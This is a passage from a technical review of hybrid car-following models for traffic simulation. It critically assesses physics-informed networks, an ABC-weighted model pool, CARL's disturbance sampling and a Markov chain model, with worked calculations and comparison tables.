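A wrong equation pulls the network away from what drivers do, but the recordings pull it around too, because a small sample gives only a rough estimate of the mean response. Suppose the equation is off by B in some situation, and that individual responses vary around the true mean with standard deviation σ. With n independent readings, the expected squared error of the weighted average above is

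$$\alpha^2\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + (1-\alpha)^2B^2, \qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad \alpha = \frac{B^2}{B^2+\sigma^2/n}.$$

Let σ be 0.8 m/s². If the equation is off by 0.2 m/s², the best α is 0.2 with 4 readings and 0.8 with 64. If it is off by 0.4 m/s², the best α is 0.5 with 4 readings and 0.94 with 64. A poor equation should therefore get less weight from the start, and the weight on any equation that isn't exactly right should fall as data accumulate. *Effective Dimensionality as an Operator Invariant for Physics-Preserving Constraint Adaptation* (2026) derives a similar trade-off for physics-informed networks in general, in which a heavier penalty always makes predictions less variable but adds bias if the equation is wrong.

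Mo and colleagues' results follow this pattern. They also tried the optimal velocity model, in which drivers adjust towards a speed that depends only on their spacing and ignore how fast they are closing on the leader. It fitted the NGSIM drivers worse than the IDM did. The hybrid built on it usually gave the equation less weight and beat the plain network only slightly, and only for some amounts of data. Its advantage became much clearer when they calibrated the equation on whole trajectories, but they also switched to measuring errors in position and speed, so the calibration may not explain all of the improvement. The position measure is also odd because it divides the error by the car's position along the road, so a 5 m error counts as 5% at the 100 m mark and 1% at the 500 m mark.

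Tuning α can't make a model reliable in situations without recordings. The first term of the loss has no direct influence there, so if the collocation states cover the situation, the network mostly follows the equation, even when the penalty has a small weight. This helps with everyday errors, because a simulated driver who drifts too close gets a sensible correction. In emergencies, however, the hybrid inherits the IDM's assumptions about how people brake, which ordinary recordings barely test.

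The equation's fitted parameters are also somewhat doubtful. In the joint version, as the number of NGSIM readings grew from 5 to 100, the IDM's time gap fell from 0.74 to 0.50 s and its maximum acceleration rose from 0.21 to 0.43 m/s². Mo and colleagues say the values begin to converge within a realistic range, but even at 0.43 m/s², a car would need at least 23 seconds to reach 10 m/s from rest.

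### Letting the data weight several equations

If no single equation is right, a modeller can keep several. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, in *A Generic Stochastic Hybrid Car-following Model Based on Approximate Bayesian Computation*, did this with eight models. (Their lead author is Jiwan Jiang, not the Jiang of the Hefei experiment.)

Bayesian calibration normally needs a formula for the probability of the recorded data under each set of parameters. That formula is hard to write down for a whole trajectory, because errors persist and build up. Approximate Bayesian computation replaces it with simulation:

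1. Pick a model and draw its parameters at random from a range fixed in advance.
2. Simulate the follower behind a recorded leader.
3. Measure how far the simulated trajectory is from the real follower's.
4. Keep the draw if the distance is small enough, and otherwise discard it.
5. After many draws, set each model's weight to its share of the draws kept.

If every model gets the same number of draws and Kₘ of those from model m survive, its weight is

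$$w_m = \frac{K_m}{\sum_k K_k}.$$

In an invented example, three models each get 1,000 draws, and the tolerance is 5 m. A draw from model A with a time gap of 1.4 s is kept because it is 3 m from the recorded trajectory on average. Another with a time gap of 0.8 s is rejected because its average distance is 8 m.

| Invented model | Draws | Kept | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 60 | 60% |
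| B | 1,000 | 30 | 30% |
| C | 1,000 | 10 | 10% |

To create a simulated driver, the program picks one of the 100 surviving draws at random and uses its model and parameters. Each draw contains a complete set of parameters, so this avoids the impossible combinations that come from sampling them separately.

The weights depend on the starting ranges as well as the data. If the modeller doubles the range of one of model A's parameters and none of the new values fit, half of A's draws are wasted. Only about 30 are kept, and A's weight falls to 43%, the same as B's, although A's best drivers are as good as before.

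Jiang and colleagues drew a million parameter sets per model. For each recorded pair of cars, they kept the few closest draws rather than every draw within a fixed tolerance, so that easily imitated drivers would not supply most of the pool. They measured closeness as a weighted sum of the errors in position (weight 0.5), speed (0.3) and acceleration (0.2). Position dominates this sum because its errors, in metres, are much larger numbers than the others. For the best single model of human driving, position accounts for nearly 90% of the weighted sum of average errors. A simulated driver that brakes at the wrong moment but ends up in roughly the right place would therefore score well.

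### What the pool gained

The pool had four models of human drivers and four controllers for automated vehicles. The human models were the IDM, the optimal velocity model and two of its extensions, the generalised force model and the full velocity difference model. Two of the controllers were simple linear rules that aim for a constant time gap or a constant distance. A third linear rule also allows for the delay before the car carries out a command, and the fourth controller plans ahead by repeated optimisation.

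For human driving, Jiang and colleagues used 150 pairs of cars from the Interstate 80 recordings, with 35 seconds of data for each pair. They fitted the models to two thirds of the pairs and tested them on the rest, rotating which pairs were held out. For automated driving, they used 160 recordings, each just under a minute long, from a Massachusetts experiment on cars with adaptive cruise control. The cars were of two models, whose names they withheld.

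They also report the Wasserstein distance, which matches simulated trajectories to recorded ones with the smallest possible total mismatch while using every simulated driver equally often. This penalises a pool with many unrealistic drivers. The table gives the lowest error of any single model for each measure.

| Recorded cars | Measure | Best single model | Weighted pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | Position error (m) | 14.7 (generalised force) | 9.6 |
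| Human drivers | Wasserstein distance | 8.5 (generalised force) | 5.8 |
| Automated, model I | Position error (m) | 1.90 (constant time gap) | 1.84 |
| Automated, model I | Wasserstein distance | 1.46 (constant time gap) | 1.44 |
| Automated, model II | Position error (m) | 2.36 (linear with delay) | 2.31 |
| Automated, model II | Wasserstein distance | 1.45 (linear with delay) | 1.74 |

The pool cut the position error by 35% for human drivers. For the automated vehicles, the gain was only 2% to 3%, and the Wasserstein distance got worse for model II. This is consistent with a pool mainly helping to capture variety, since cars of the same model presumably run the same software. But part of the gain for human drivers may be because there were eight million draws to choose from for the pool and only one million for each single model.

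The generalised force model received about 65% of the weight for human drivers, and the four human models together received more than 97%. The linear controller with delay received none, even though its position error on the test recordings, 17.1 m, was lower than that of every human model except the generalised force model. This is probably because a model gains weight by matching one particular recording very closely, whereas its test error also depends on how well the surviving draws suit other drivers.

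The controllers may have received low weights simply because they couldn't use longer time gaps. The linear controllers that aim for a time gap were limited to values between 0.8 and 1.2 s, while the IDM's range went up to 2.5 s. Jiang and colleagues instead take the low weights as evidence that automated vehicles follow differently from people.

The IDM did surprisingly badly on the human data, with a position error of 30.6 m. This may be partly because the published formulas subtract the leader's length from the spacing for the other human models but not for the IDM. The IDM's minimum gap, at most 3 m, would then run from front bumper to front bumper, and the simulated driver would try to stop inside the car ahead. If the program used the formula as printed, the comparison was unfair to the IDM, though one car length can't explain the whole error. On the automated vehicles, the IDM received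 31% of the weight for model I and the largest share for model II.

### Varied drivers or a better average?

Mo and colleagues' physics-informed network gives a better model of the average driver. Both parts of its loss are squared errors, so it averages away the differences between drivers, as a cloned network does.

The training data had little variety. Mo and colleagues fitted the IDM and the optimal velocity model to every NGSIM drive, then kept only the 50 drives whose parameters were closest to those of the most typical drive. They said they did this to reduce heterogeneity, and left differences between drivers to future work. Their method might suit that work well, because NGSIM filmed each car too briefly to train an ordinary network for each driver, and the penalty helped most when recordings were very short.

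The weighted pool produces varied drivers. One simulated car may follow the generalised force model with a short reaction to spacing changes, and the next may follow the IDM with a long time gap. If each car keeps the model and parameters drawn for it, these differences between drivers last. In the 2023 preprint of their paper, Jiang and colleagues also claimed to handle variation within a driver, but each of the eight models always gives the same response to the same situation with the same parameters. To make a driver inconsistent, the simulator would have to draw again during the run, and their experiments don't test whether the result resembles human driving.

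Some of the variety may also come from the selection rather than from real drivers. If every real driver had a time gap of 1.5 s and the selection accepted anything from 1.2 to 1.8 s, the simulated drivers would differ in time gap when real drivers do not. Jiang and colleagues found that the models' weights barely changed when they kept 10 or 15 draws per recording instead of 5, but that check doesn't measure how widely the parameters spread within each model.

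A pool also can't produce behaviour that none of its models can produce. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a pool will fail to reproduce real driving if it contains neither the true model nor a similar one. None of their eight models includes a driver who looks away from the road, so changing the weights can't make the pool represent one.

Some later hybrids aim to capture variety in driving. Lei and colleagues mention a physics-informed network from 2023 that predicts quantiles of acceleration, and the 2026 survey lists one trained against a classifier to represent uncertainty in car-following. *A generative car-following model conditioned on driving styles* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents an IDM-based hybrid that can generate driving in a chosen style, including styles absent from the data. *Modeling car following behaviors considering driver heterogeneity* (2025) gives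 the IDM separate parameter distributions for different driving styles and regimes. It finds that random simulation reproduces human following more accurately than deterministic simulation, which agrees with the pool's results on human drivers.

*Physics-Informed Diffusion Models for Vehicle Speed Trajectory Generation* (2026) evaluates its models by how well they match whole distributions of speed and acceleration, and its best model matched them much more closely than a Markov chain did. However, that model generates complete speed profiles rather than responses to a leading vehicle, so it could not simulate the driver behind an automated vehicle that brakes unexpectedly.

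## CARL, which imitates at short gaps and samples at longer ones

CARL simulates a driver with the IDM but overrides it every so often. During an override, the acceleration or braking comes from a small network trained by behaviour cloning if the leader is very close, and from a random draw otherwise. Poudel, Li and Li (2024) built the model in *CARL* because IDM traffic was far calmer than recorded motorway traffic. EnduRL, the 2023 version, already used random draws but had no network. The 2024 paper also uses the name CARL for its automated-vehicle controllers, but here it means only the human-driver model.

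### The recordings behind the design

The recordings come from I-24 MOTION, which films 6.75 km of interstate near Nashville from 40 tall poles. Poudel and colleagues kept a reading only if it met four conditions:

- The car had a leader.
- Both cars were in the same lane for at least 5 s.
- The follower was moving at more than 10% of the speed limit, which excludes cars approaching stationary traffic.
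- The space headway was under 124 m, the distance a car covers in 4 s at the speed limit, which excludes free driving.

This left 172,000 recorded accelerations. As described earlier, 68% of them were within 0.5 m/s² of zero, compared with 92% in traffic simulated using the IDM with random noise.

A sample of 172,000 readings is small for this source. At 25 readings per second, it amounts to less than two hours of one car's driving. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Virtual trajectories for I-24 MOTION*, report that a four-hour recording typically holds between 100 and 310 million position readings. A large share of rush-hour traffic should meet the four conditions, so Poudel and colleagues presumably used a small part of the data or thinned it out. The 68% may therefore depend on which part they used.

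### Why the recorded drivers look rougher

The comparison counts against the IDM only if the real and simulated drivers faced similar traffic, and they probably didn't. Ji and colleagues describe a wave on I-24 in which the average speed in the car-pool lane fell from 60 mph to almost zero within 40 s, an average deceleration of 0.67 m/s². Any driver caught in that wave, human or IDM, would have spent much of those 40 s outside the central band. The simulated cars apparently drove on the ring, where the waves were much smaller and speeds stayed between about 2 and 8 m/s.

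The low-speed filter may have widened the difference. It removed real cars moving at less than 10% of the speed limit, or 3.1 m/s, but Poudel and colleagues don't mention applying it to the simulated cars. Both sets of accelerations cover densities from 70 to 150 vehicles per km. If these are vehicles per lane and cars are 5 m long, evenly flowing IDM traffic at default settings falls below 3.1 m/s at about 99 vehicles per km. It stops at 143, where every car is at its minimum gap of 2 m. Cars crawling in such traffic have little speed to gain or lose.

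The IDM's parameters also came from a textbook. With a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s², the equation can produce the recorded accelerations between 1 and 3 m/s² only through the added noise. Calibration would probably raise that limit, but the effect on the 92% is hard to predict. A higher maximum acceleration makes each driver respond more strongly but also damps stop-and-go waves, so drivers have less to respond to.

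Measurement noise could account for a surprisingly large part of the difference. If both distributions were bell curves, 92% within 0.5 m/s² would correspond to a standard deviation of 0.29 m/s², and 68% to one of 0.50 m/s². Independent noise adds to the variance, so the noise needed to turn the first into the second is

$$\sqrt{0.50^2 - 0.29^2} \approx 0.41 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

Gloudemans, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *I-24 MOTION*, compared the system's output with vehicle positions marked by hand and found that the error along the road had a standard deviation of 2.6 feet (0.79 m). Smoothing removes the fastest errors but leaves slower ones. A position error that swings half a metre each way every six seconds looks like an acceleration with a standard deviation of 0.39 m/s². Errors on that timescale are plausible because, with six cameras per pole, a car enters a new camera's view about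 every 28 m, which takes 5.6 s at 5 m/s. Gloudemans and colleagues also list small camera shifts caused by sun and temperature among the known faults.

The processing has the opposite effect on the extremes. After smoothing, practically all accelerations in both of Gloudemans and colleagues' test scenes were below 10 ft/s² (3.05 m/s²), their limit for physical plausibility. Poudel and colleagues' recorded distribution ends at almost exactly the same value. Its ±3 m/s² range may therefore reflect the smoothing as much as the drivers, who can brake at 8 m/s² or more in an emergency.

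A fairer comparison would simulate a calibrated IDM driver behind each recorded leader, so that the real and simulated drivers faced the same traffic. It would also add realistic camera errors to the simulated positions before computing accelerations. Real drivers might still appear rougher than the IDM, but probably by less than 24 percentage points.

### How CARL produces a disturbance

Poudel and colleagues call each interruption a perturbation. The program creates one as follows:

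1. It draws a number of disturbances for each simulated driver, between 10 and 30 per six minutes, with every number equally likely. The average is 20, or one every 18 s.
2. When a disturbance is due, it checks the distance to the leader.
3. If the distance is less than 5 m, it takes the acceleration from a network with 801 weights, trained by behavioural cloning.
4. If the distance is more than 5 m, it draws an acceleration between −3 and 3 m/s², again with every value equally likely.
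5. It draws a duration, and the driver holds the acceleration for that long.

Between disturbances the IDM presumably drives, as it does during the warm-up at the start of each run.

The duration depends on the strength of the disturbance. In the recordings, stronger accelerations tended to be shorter, so the program gives them a shorter most common duration, τ̃, somewhere between the shortest and longest durations observed, τ_min and τ_max. It then draws the actual duration τ from a triangular distribution, whose probability density rises in a straight line to a peak at τ̃ and falls in a straight line after it:

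$$p(\tau) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{2(\tau-\tau_{\min})}{(\tau_{\max}-\tau_{\min})(\tilde\tau-\tau_{\min})} & \text{if } \tau_{\min}\le\tau<\tilde\tau\\[2ex] \dfrac{2(\tau_{\max}-\tau)}{(\tau_{\max}-\tau_{\min})(\tau_{\max}-\tilde\tau)} & \text{if } \tilde\tau\le\tau\le\tau_{\max}. \end{cases}$$

The mean of a triangular distribution is the average of its two ends and its peak. Suppose the observed durations ran from 1 to 10 s. For very gentle disturbances, the distribution would peak at 10 s and the mean duration would be (1 + 10 + 10)/3 = 7 s. For disturbances of 3 m/s², it would peak at 1 s, but the mean would still be 4 s, and braking that hard for 4 s takes 12 m/s off a car's speed. The strongest disturbances would therefore last more than half as long as the gentlest on average, and some would last far longer than hard braking normally does.

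The range of 10 to 30 disturbances is the closest CARL comes to a lasting difference between drivers, since one simulated driver may be disturbed three times as often as another. The range comes from the recordings, but disturbances are difficult to count over six minutes because the recording system often loses a vehicle under a bridge or behind a lorry and then records it as a new one. Ji and colleagues say that this makes the trajectories unsuitable for studying long-term following. If Poudel and colleagues scaled up counts from shorter pieces, chance alone could have produced the range. For example, in pieces of 36 s, one disturbance would scale up to 10 per six minutes and three to 30, and identical drivers would easily differ by that much.

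### Random accelerations, not random headways

CARL samples accelerations when the distance to the leader is large, and the distances themselves result from how the cars move. A much older branch of traffic research instead treats headways, the times between successive vehicles passing a fixed point, as random, usually to decide when cars should enter a simulation.

The simplest choice is the exponential distribution, which assumes that vehicles arrive independently of one another. At 1,800 vehicles per hour in one lane, the average headway is 2 s, and the exponential distribution puts 22% of headways below half a second, which is absurd for cars in a single lane. Richard Cowan's models split each headway into a tracking part and a free part. According to *Modeling Headway in Heterogeneous and Mixed Traffic Flow* (2025), Cowan found the third of his four models, M3, adequate in most cases.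 *Analysis of Queue Length Prediction from Probe Vehicles Problem* (2020) describes M3 as a mixture of bunched vehicles, which follow at a constant headway Δ, and free vehicles with longer headways. If a share φ of the vehicles is free, the probability of a headway no longer than h is

$$P(H \le h) = 1-\varphi\, e^{-\lambda(h-\Delta)} \qquad\text{for } h\ge\Delta,$$

and zero for anything shorter than Δ. The constant λ sets how quickly long headways become rare, and the mean headway is Δ + φ/λ. If 60% of vehicles follow at 1 s and the overall average is 2 s, free vehicles must average 3.5 s.

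Such a distribution can place a car 1.2 s behind another at the entrance to a road, but a car-following model must then control the car. Bishi, Bowman and Miller (2026) combined the two in *Beyond corridor averages* to simulate 1.4 km of a Californian motorway. They drew arrival times from either an exponential distribution or a shifted Erlang-2, which adds two exponential times to a fixed minimum headway, and simulated the driving from there with the IDM. Compared with the exponential, the shifted Erlang-2 cut the error in vehicle counts by about 28% overall and by 47% at the first detector. The accurate counts are little evidence of realistic driving, because Bishi and colleagues set the average headway in each lane from the observed counts. Speeds were off by about 16% on average.

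### Does the mixture reproduce the recordings?

CARL's purpose is to bring the share of gentle accelerations down from 92% towards 68%. The range from −0.5 to 0.5 m/s² covers only a sixth of the range from −3 to 3 m/s², so about 17% of the uniform draws are gentle. If the IDM drives the rest of the time and disturbances fill a share q of the driving, matching the recordings requires

$$0.92(1-q) + 0.167q = 0.68,$$

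which gives q = 0.32. In six minutes, that is 115 s of disturbance. With 20 disturbances, each would have to last nearly 6 s. Gentle disturbances last longer, so they take up more of the time than their number suggests. With durations between 1 and 10 s, allowing for this raises q only slightly, to about 0.34.

The durations could well be long enough, since limits of 1 and 10 s give an average of 5.5 s. But matching the share in the middle of the distribution doesn't reproduce its shape. A uniform draw makes an acceleration between 2.5 and 3 m/s² just as likely as one between 0 and 0.5 m/s². If disturbances filled 32% of the time, a driver would spend about three seconds in every minute braking harder than 2 m/s², and just as long accelerating that hard. Poudel and colleagues found that stronger accelerations were shorter and less frequent in the recordings, but their model reproduces only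 the shorter durations. Drawing from the recorded accelerations instead of a uniform range would have preserved both patterns more closely.

On the ring, many of the harder disturbances would also end early. Poudel and colleagues ran it at 85 vehicles per km, where cars average about 3 to 5 m/s. A car doing 4 m/s that brakes at 3 m/s² stops after 1.3 s. Its acceleration is then zero for the rest of the disturbance, and that time counts as gentle driving. The upper speed limit of 30 m/s matters much less, because the cars in front keep everyone well below it, but a driver who accelerates at 3 m/s² soon runs into the car ahead unless something intervenes. The distribution of accelerations in the simulation could therefore differ considerably from the one they were sampled from.

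### Draws that ignore the leader

At gaps above 5 m, the program chooses acceleration at random, regardless of the traffic. It doesn't use even the closing speed, which determines most of the danger. A driver 6 m behind a stationary car therefore has the same chance of accelerating at 2 m/s² as a driver with 60 m of clear road.

A driver doing 25 m/s who is 20 m behind a leader doing 20 m/s needs to brake at about 0.6 m/s². Only 40% of the uniform draws give braking that hard, and half of all draws speed the car up. Accelerating at 3 m/s², the follower would reach the leader in 2.4 s unless the simulator overrode the disturbance. Real drivers do sometimes press the accelerator by mistake, but seldom this hard while closing on another car. The draws can also make a driver brake at 3 m/s² on a nearly empty road for no reason. Such braking is useful for testing whether an automated vehicle behind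 can cope, but it happens as often in light traffic as in a queue.

One advantage of ignoring the leader is that the driver behaves much like a distracted person, not responding for several seconds during a disturbance. If an automated vehicle brakes suddenly for a shadow, a CARL driver behind it in the middle of a mild disturbance keeps going, and the simulation can record a rear-end collision that would not occur with only IDM drivers.

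However, disturbances would have to fill 32% of driving to match the recordings, so about a third of drivers would be unresponsive at any given moment. A tester would then have no basis for calling the resulting number of collisions realistic. The disturbances also combine unresponsiveness with changes in speed, whereas a person looking at a phone usually keeps a steady speed. To represent distraction, the program could hold the driver's last acceleration for a second or two, at a frequency taken from studies of where drivers look.

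### Where the 5 m threshold falls

Poudel and colleagues reason that the model should imitate people most carefully when cars are close together, because small changes in acceleration have bigger consequences there. They call the 5 m threshold a space headway, but it makes sense only as the gap between the cars, because two 5 m long cars with a space headway of 5 m would be touching.

Read as a gap, it still measures danger poorly, because it takes no account of speed. The table applies the rule to three situations.

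| Situation | Speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Gap ÷ speed (s) | Source of the disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawling in a queue | 2 | 4 | 2.0 | Cloned network |
| Average conditions on the ring | 4.8 | 6.8 | 1.4 | Random draw |
| Tailgating on a motorway | 25 | 10 | 0.4 | Random draw |

The tailgater is in by far the most danger, yet CARL gives it a random acceleration. At 25 m/s, a car covers 5 m in a fifth of a second, so nearly all motorway following happens at gaps above the threshold. At those speeds CARL works almost entirely by EnduRL's sampling, and the network has little effect. A threshold based on time, such as a TTC of 4 s or a time gap of 1 s, would fit Poudel and colleagues' reasoning better.

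The network is used more often on the ring, where the average gap is 6.8 m and many cars in the slow part of a wave are within 5 m of their leaders. But an IDM driver at default settings keeps a 5 m gap at about 3 m/s, which is also the data filter's cutoff. If Poudel and colleagues trained the network on the filtered recordings, most of the cars it controls would be slower than those in its training data, even though they chose it specifically for these short gaps.

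Short gaps are also what I-24 MOTION measures worst in relative terms. The system records where the back of each car is, so computing a gap requires both cars' positions and the follower's length. Gloudemans and colleagues report a standard deviation of 2.5 feet, or 0.76 m, for errors in length. If all three errors are independent, the error in the gap is

$$\sqrt{0.79^2+0.79^2+0.76^2} \approx 1.35 \text{ m}.$$

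Neighbouring cars filmed by the same camera probably share some of their error, which would make the error in the gap between them smaller. Even so, a true gap of 3 m could easily appear as 2 or 4 m. In a test in congested traffic, about 2% of the trajectories overlapped another vehicle at some point, which implies a negative gap. Gloudemans and colleagues left correcting unrealistic distances between vehicles to later versions of their software.

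A network trained on squared error would also average out differences between drivers, so at short gaps CARL probably replaces varied behaviour with a typical response. Under the five steps, the driver then holds that response for the drawn duration, so CARL loses the main strength of a cloned network, its ability to react at every time step. If the network predicts 1 m/s² because the leader is pulling away, that acceleration may be sensible for half a second, but holding it for 5 s adds 5 m/s to the follower's speed whatever the leader does next.

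### What Poudel and colleagues checked

The 2024 paper presents the hybrid as a more accurate representation of real driving, but its experiments measure how well controllers for automated vehicles cope with the disturbed traffic, not how closely that traffic matches the recordings. Poudel and colleagues show the distribution of accelerations for I-24 and the IDM but not for CARL, although they could have computed it from their existing runs.

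They also don't report how accurately the cloned network predicts recorded accelerations, or any results for a model that uses only the network or only the random draws. Without these results, we can't tell whether adding the network to EnduRL's sampling changed the simulated drivers much or made them more realistic.

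## The Markov chain model, which samples recorded accelerations

At gaps above 5 m, CARL draws its accelerations at random, without regard to the traffic. *Data is All You Need* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later model, the Markov chain car-following model, which also draws at random, but only from accelerations that real drivers chose in a similar situation. A Markov chain is a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. The model is essentially a very large table of recorded behaviour, with no equation for how people drive and no parameters such as a desired speed.

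Most of the recordings come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains 20-second clips of traffic that the robotaxi company's vehicles recorded in six American cities. Chung and colleagues extracted 32,753 cases of one human driver following another at a gap of up to 45 m. They built the table from 90% of the cases and kept the rest for testing. After trimming, the average case lasts only 9.4 s.

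### Building the table and taking a step

The model describes a situation by the follower's speed, the closing speed and the gap, which the paper calls spacing. Chung and colleagues divided speed into 230 bands of about 0.09 m/s, closing speed into 1,041 bands of about 0.02 m/s and gap into 357 bands of about 0.13 m. These bands combine into 85 million bins, but the recordings fall into only 1.46 million of them, with about two readings in each.

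Two readings are too few to sample from, so a program merges every bin that has fewer than ten readings into its nearest neighbour and repeats this until none is left. The result is 123,235 clusters with an average of about 23 readings. The program then counts how often each cluster followed each other cluster 0.1 s later:

$$P(C \to C') = \frac{\text{times } C' \text{ came next after } C}{\text{times any cluster came next after } C}.$$

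Suppose a simulated driver is travelling at 8 m/s, 12 m behind a leader travelling at 7.5 m/s, and the cluster matching this situation has 20 recorded transitions, of which 10 led to cluster A, 6 to cluster B and 4 back to the same cluster. The program therefore picks A with probability 0.5. If it picks A, it draws one of the accelerations recorded there, say −0.6 m/s². Over the next 0.1 s, the follower slows to 7.94 m/s and travels 0.797 m while the leader travels 0.75 m, so the gap shrinks to 11.95 m. The program then looks up the cluster for this new situation and repeats the process. The new cluster may not be A, because the program used A only to choose a set of accelerations.

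A deterministic version takes the most probable next cluster and uses its mean acceleration. Like a behaviour-cloning network trained on squared error, it averages out the variety in the recordings.

New recordings are easy to add because they only change the counts. Chung and colleagues expect the model to keep improving as more data arrives, but their rule for choosing the width of the bands may limit the improvement. The rule narrows each band in proportion to the cube root of the number of readings, so with three dimensions the number of bins grows about as fast as the data. The dataset has about six times as many readings of people following other people as of people following Waymo's vehicles, but the grid for the first group has 15 times as many bins. If the grid is recalculated by this rule, more data makes the clusters finer without adding many readings to each. A reaction that one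 driver in 100 shows would still be missing from most clusters of 23 readings.

### Rare reactions and lasting habits

The model may leave out rare reactions even when they were recorded. Within each cluster, Chung and colleagues found the quartiles, which cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the accelerations, and removed any value more than 1.5 times the interquartile range outside them. If the quartiles are −0.2 and 0.2 m/s², the interquartile range is 0.4 and the limits are −0.8 and 0.8 m/s², so a reading from a driver who braked at 3 m/s² would be removed from the table. The rule is meant to remove sensor noise, but it can also remove real hard braking by drivers who reacted late.

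All simulated drivers draw from the same table, so none has lasting habits. Such habits would be hard to learn from the recordings, because the longest case lasts under 16 s. A cluster's ten or more readings can come from very few people, since one car supplies ten readings a second.

The model also leaves out what the driver was just doing. Chung and colleagues justify this by citing *Assessing Markov Property in Driving Behaviors* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) as confirmation that car-following has the Markov property, but that study's results are mixed. It tested whether earlier states helped predict the next one, beyond the two cars' current speeds and the distance between them. Depending on the threshold, 60% to 67% of 134 human drives in one dataset were consistent with the Markov property. In another, only 25% to 31% of 61 drives were, and the drivers' behaviour depended on the last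 three to four seconds on average. This is close to the five seconds that Zhang and Sun found.

The model's lack of memory matters most for inattention. Suppose that in some situation one in ten recorded drivers was looking away from the road. In real traffic, a tenth of drivers might then fail to react for 1.5 s. The model draws a new acceleration every 0.1 s, so it would have to draw from inattentive drivers 15 times in a row to produce a lapse of that length, which has a probability of 0.1¹⁵. The model's actual probability would be higher, because inattentive drivers make up a larger share of the readings in dangerous situations, but such lapses would still be far too rare.

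### Scores on the Waymo and Phoenix recordings

Chung and colleagues compared the model with six equations, including the IDM, the IDM with noise and Gipps's model. The best-performing of the six was a version of the full velocity difference model in which the driver's preferred speed rises with the gap along an S-shaped curve. The table gives results for human drivers following other human drivers in the Waymo test data. For the whole-trajectory results, each model was used to simulate the follower behind a recorded leader.

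| Model | Next-step acceleration error (m/s²) | Average position error (m) | Final position error (m) | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 2.80 | 1.88 | 3.77 | 0.15% |
| Gipps | 1.11 | 1.99 | 3.89 | 0.15% |
| S-curve | 1.79 | 1.55 | 3.52 | 1.65% |
| IDM with noise, best of 15 attempts | – | 1.84 | 3.65 | – |
| Markov chain, deterministic | 0.64 | 1.61 | 4.22 | 3.05% |
| Markov chain, one random attempt | 0.83 | 1.61 | 4.25 | 3.14% |
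| Markov chain, best of 10 attempts | – | 1.08 | 2.53 | – |
| Markov chain, best of 15 attempts | – | 1.03 | 2.36 | – |

The Markov chain model clearly predicts next-step acceleration more accurately than the equations, but it had an advantage. Its table contains recorded accelerations, whereas Chung and colleagues fitted the equations to speeds over whole trajectories. The fitted IDM's error of 2.80 m/s² is so large for city traffic that always predicting zero acceleration might have been more accurate. Treiber and Kesting had warned against fitting to speed errors.

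The Markov chain model loses most of its advantage when it has only one attempt at a whole trajectory. Its average position error is lower than the IDM's but slightly higher than the S-curve equation's, and its final position error is higher than that of every equation tested. It also collides about 20 times as often as the IDM. These position errors exclude any case in which a deterministic model crashed or every attempt by a random model did, so they omit the Markov chain model's worst runs.

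The results were similar for 106 pairs of human drivers filmed from a helicopter in Phoenix, Arizona. These recordings last 26 s on average, so errors had longer to build up. With one attempt, the Markov chain model had an average position error of 5.5 m, against 5.6 m for the S-curve equation and 7.5 m for the IDM. Its final position error was 11.1 m, against 10.1 m for the S-curve equation and 11.3 m for the IDM. The best of 15 attempts had an average error of 4.2 m and a final error of 7.6 m. The Markov chain model collided in 10 of the 106 cases and the IDM in 3.

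Chung and colleagues didn't use any of the Phoenix videos for training, and they describe the two datasets as coming from entirely different environments. However, Phoenix is one of the cities in the Waymo data. The test shows that the table works with a different recording method and longer drives, but it is weaker evidence that the table would work in a city missing from its data.

### Why the best of many attempts rewards variety

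Researchers who forecast traffic often let a model make several predictions and score only the one closest to the recording. The usual number is six, according to *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026). This is reasonable because a driver could have done several things and the recording shows only one.

Suppose real drivers end up 4 m ahead of a point or 4 m behind it, equally often. One model always predicts that point, a second reproduces the real split, and a third picks any whole number of metres from 8 m behind to 8 m ahead.

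| Prediction | Expected error, one attempt (m) | Expected error, best of 15 (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the midpoint | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| The real split | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Any whole metre within 8 m | 5.2 | 0.5 |

With one attempt, the correct model does no better than the midpoint, so single-attempt scores unfairly penalise realistic randomness. With 15 attempts, the correct model wins, but the third model also beats the midpoint easily. It does so even though it puts most drivers where nobody went, because only its best attempt counts.

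Thiede and Brahma (2019), in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, proved a general version of this. A network trained to minimise the error of its closest prediction learns approximately the square root of the true probability density, rescaled so that it integrates to one. The square root of the bell curve exp(−x²/2σ²) is exp(−x²/4σ²), a bell curve with a standard deviation 41% too large. Chung and colleagues used the error of the closest prediction only to score their model, not to train it, but this score favours a model whose drivers vary too much over one whose drivers vary too little.

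Other researchers disagree about how much such scores show. *Likelihood-Based Diverse Sampling for Trajectory Forecasting* (2020) says they tend to reward predictions that are both diverse and realistic. *Diverse Multiple Trajectory Prediction Using a Two-stage Prediction Network* (2022) objects that they depend only on the distance from the recorded path, so they can't show whether the predictions are realistic. Knoche and colleagues add that a model can improve its score by clustering its predictions around the most likely outcome, which raises the chance of a very close match.

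The only other random model in the comparison was the IDM with noise, and it probably had too little noise to benefit from extra attempts. Chung and colleagues chose its noise level by minimising the squared speed error. Random noise adds variance to that error, so minimising it tends to push the noise down to the smallest amount allowed, 0.01 m/s². Fifteen attempts improved the model's average position error by just 0.05 m. An IDM with realistic noise, or with different parameters for each driver, would have been a much stronger competitor.

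A simulator can't choose the best of 15 attempts, because it has no recording to compare them with. Checking whether the simulated outcomes have the right spread would be more useful for a test of automated vehicles. If the model is realistic, the recorded driver should end up within the middle 80% of simulated positions in about 80% of cases. Chung and colleagues could calculate this from the trajectories they already have.

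### A test that a deterministic equation also passes

Chung and colleagues also used a statistical test to argue that their simulated trajectories are indistinguishable from real ones. They looked up the probability of every transition in a trajectory and took the geometric mean. For example, three transitions with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 give the cube root of 0.01, or about 0.22. They then compared the means for simulated and recorded trajectories using the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than in another.

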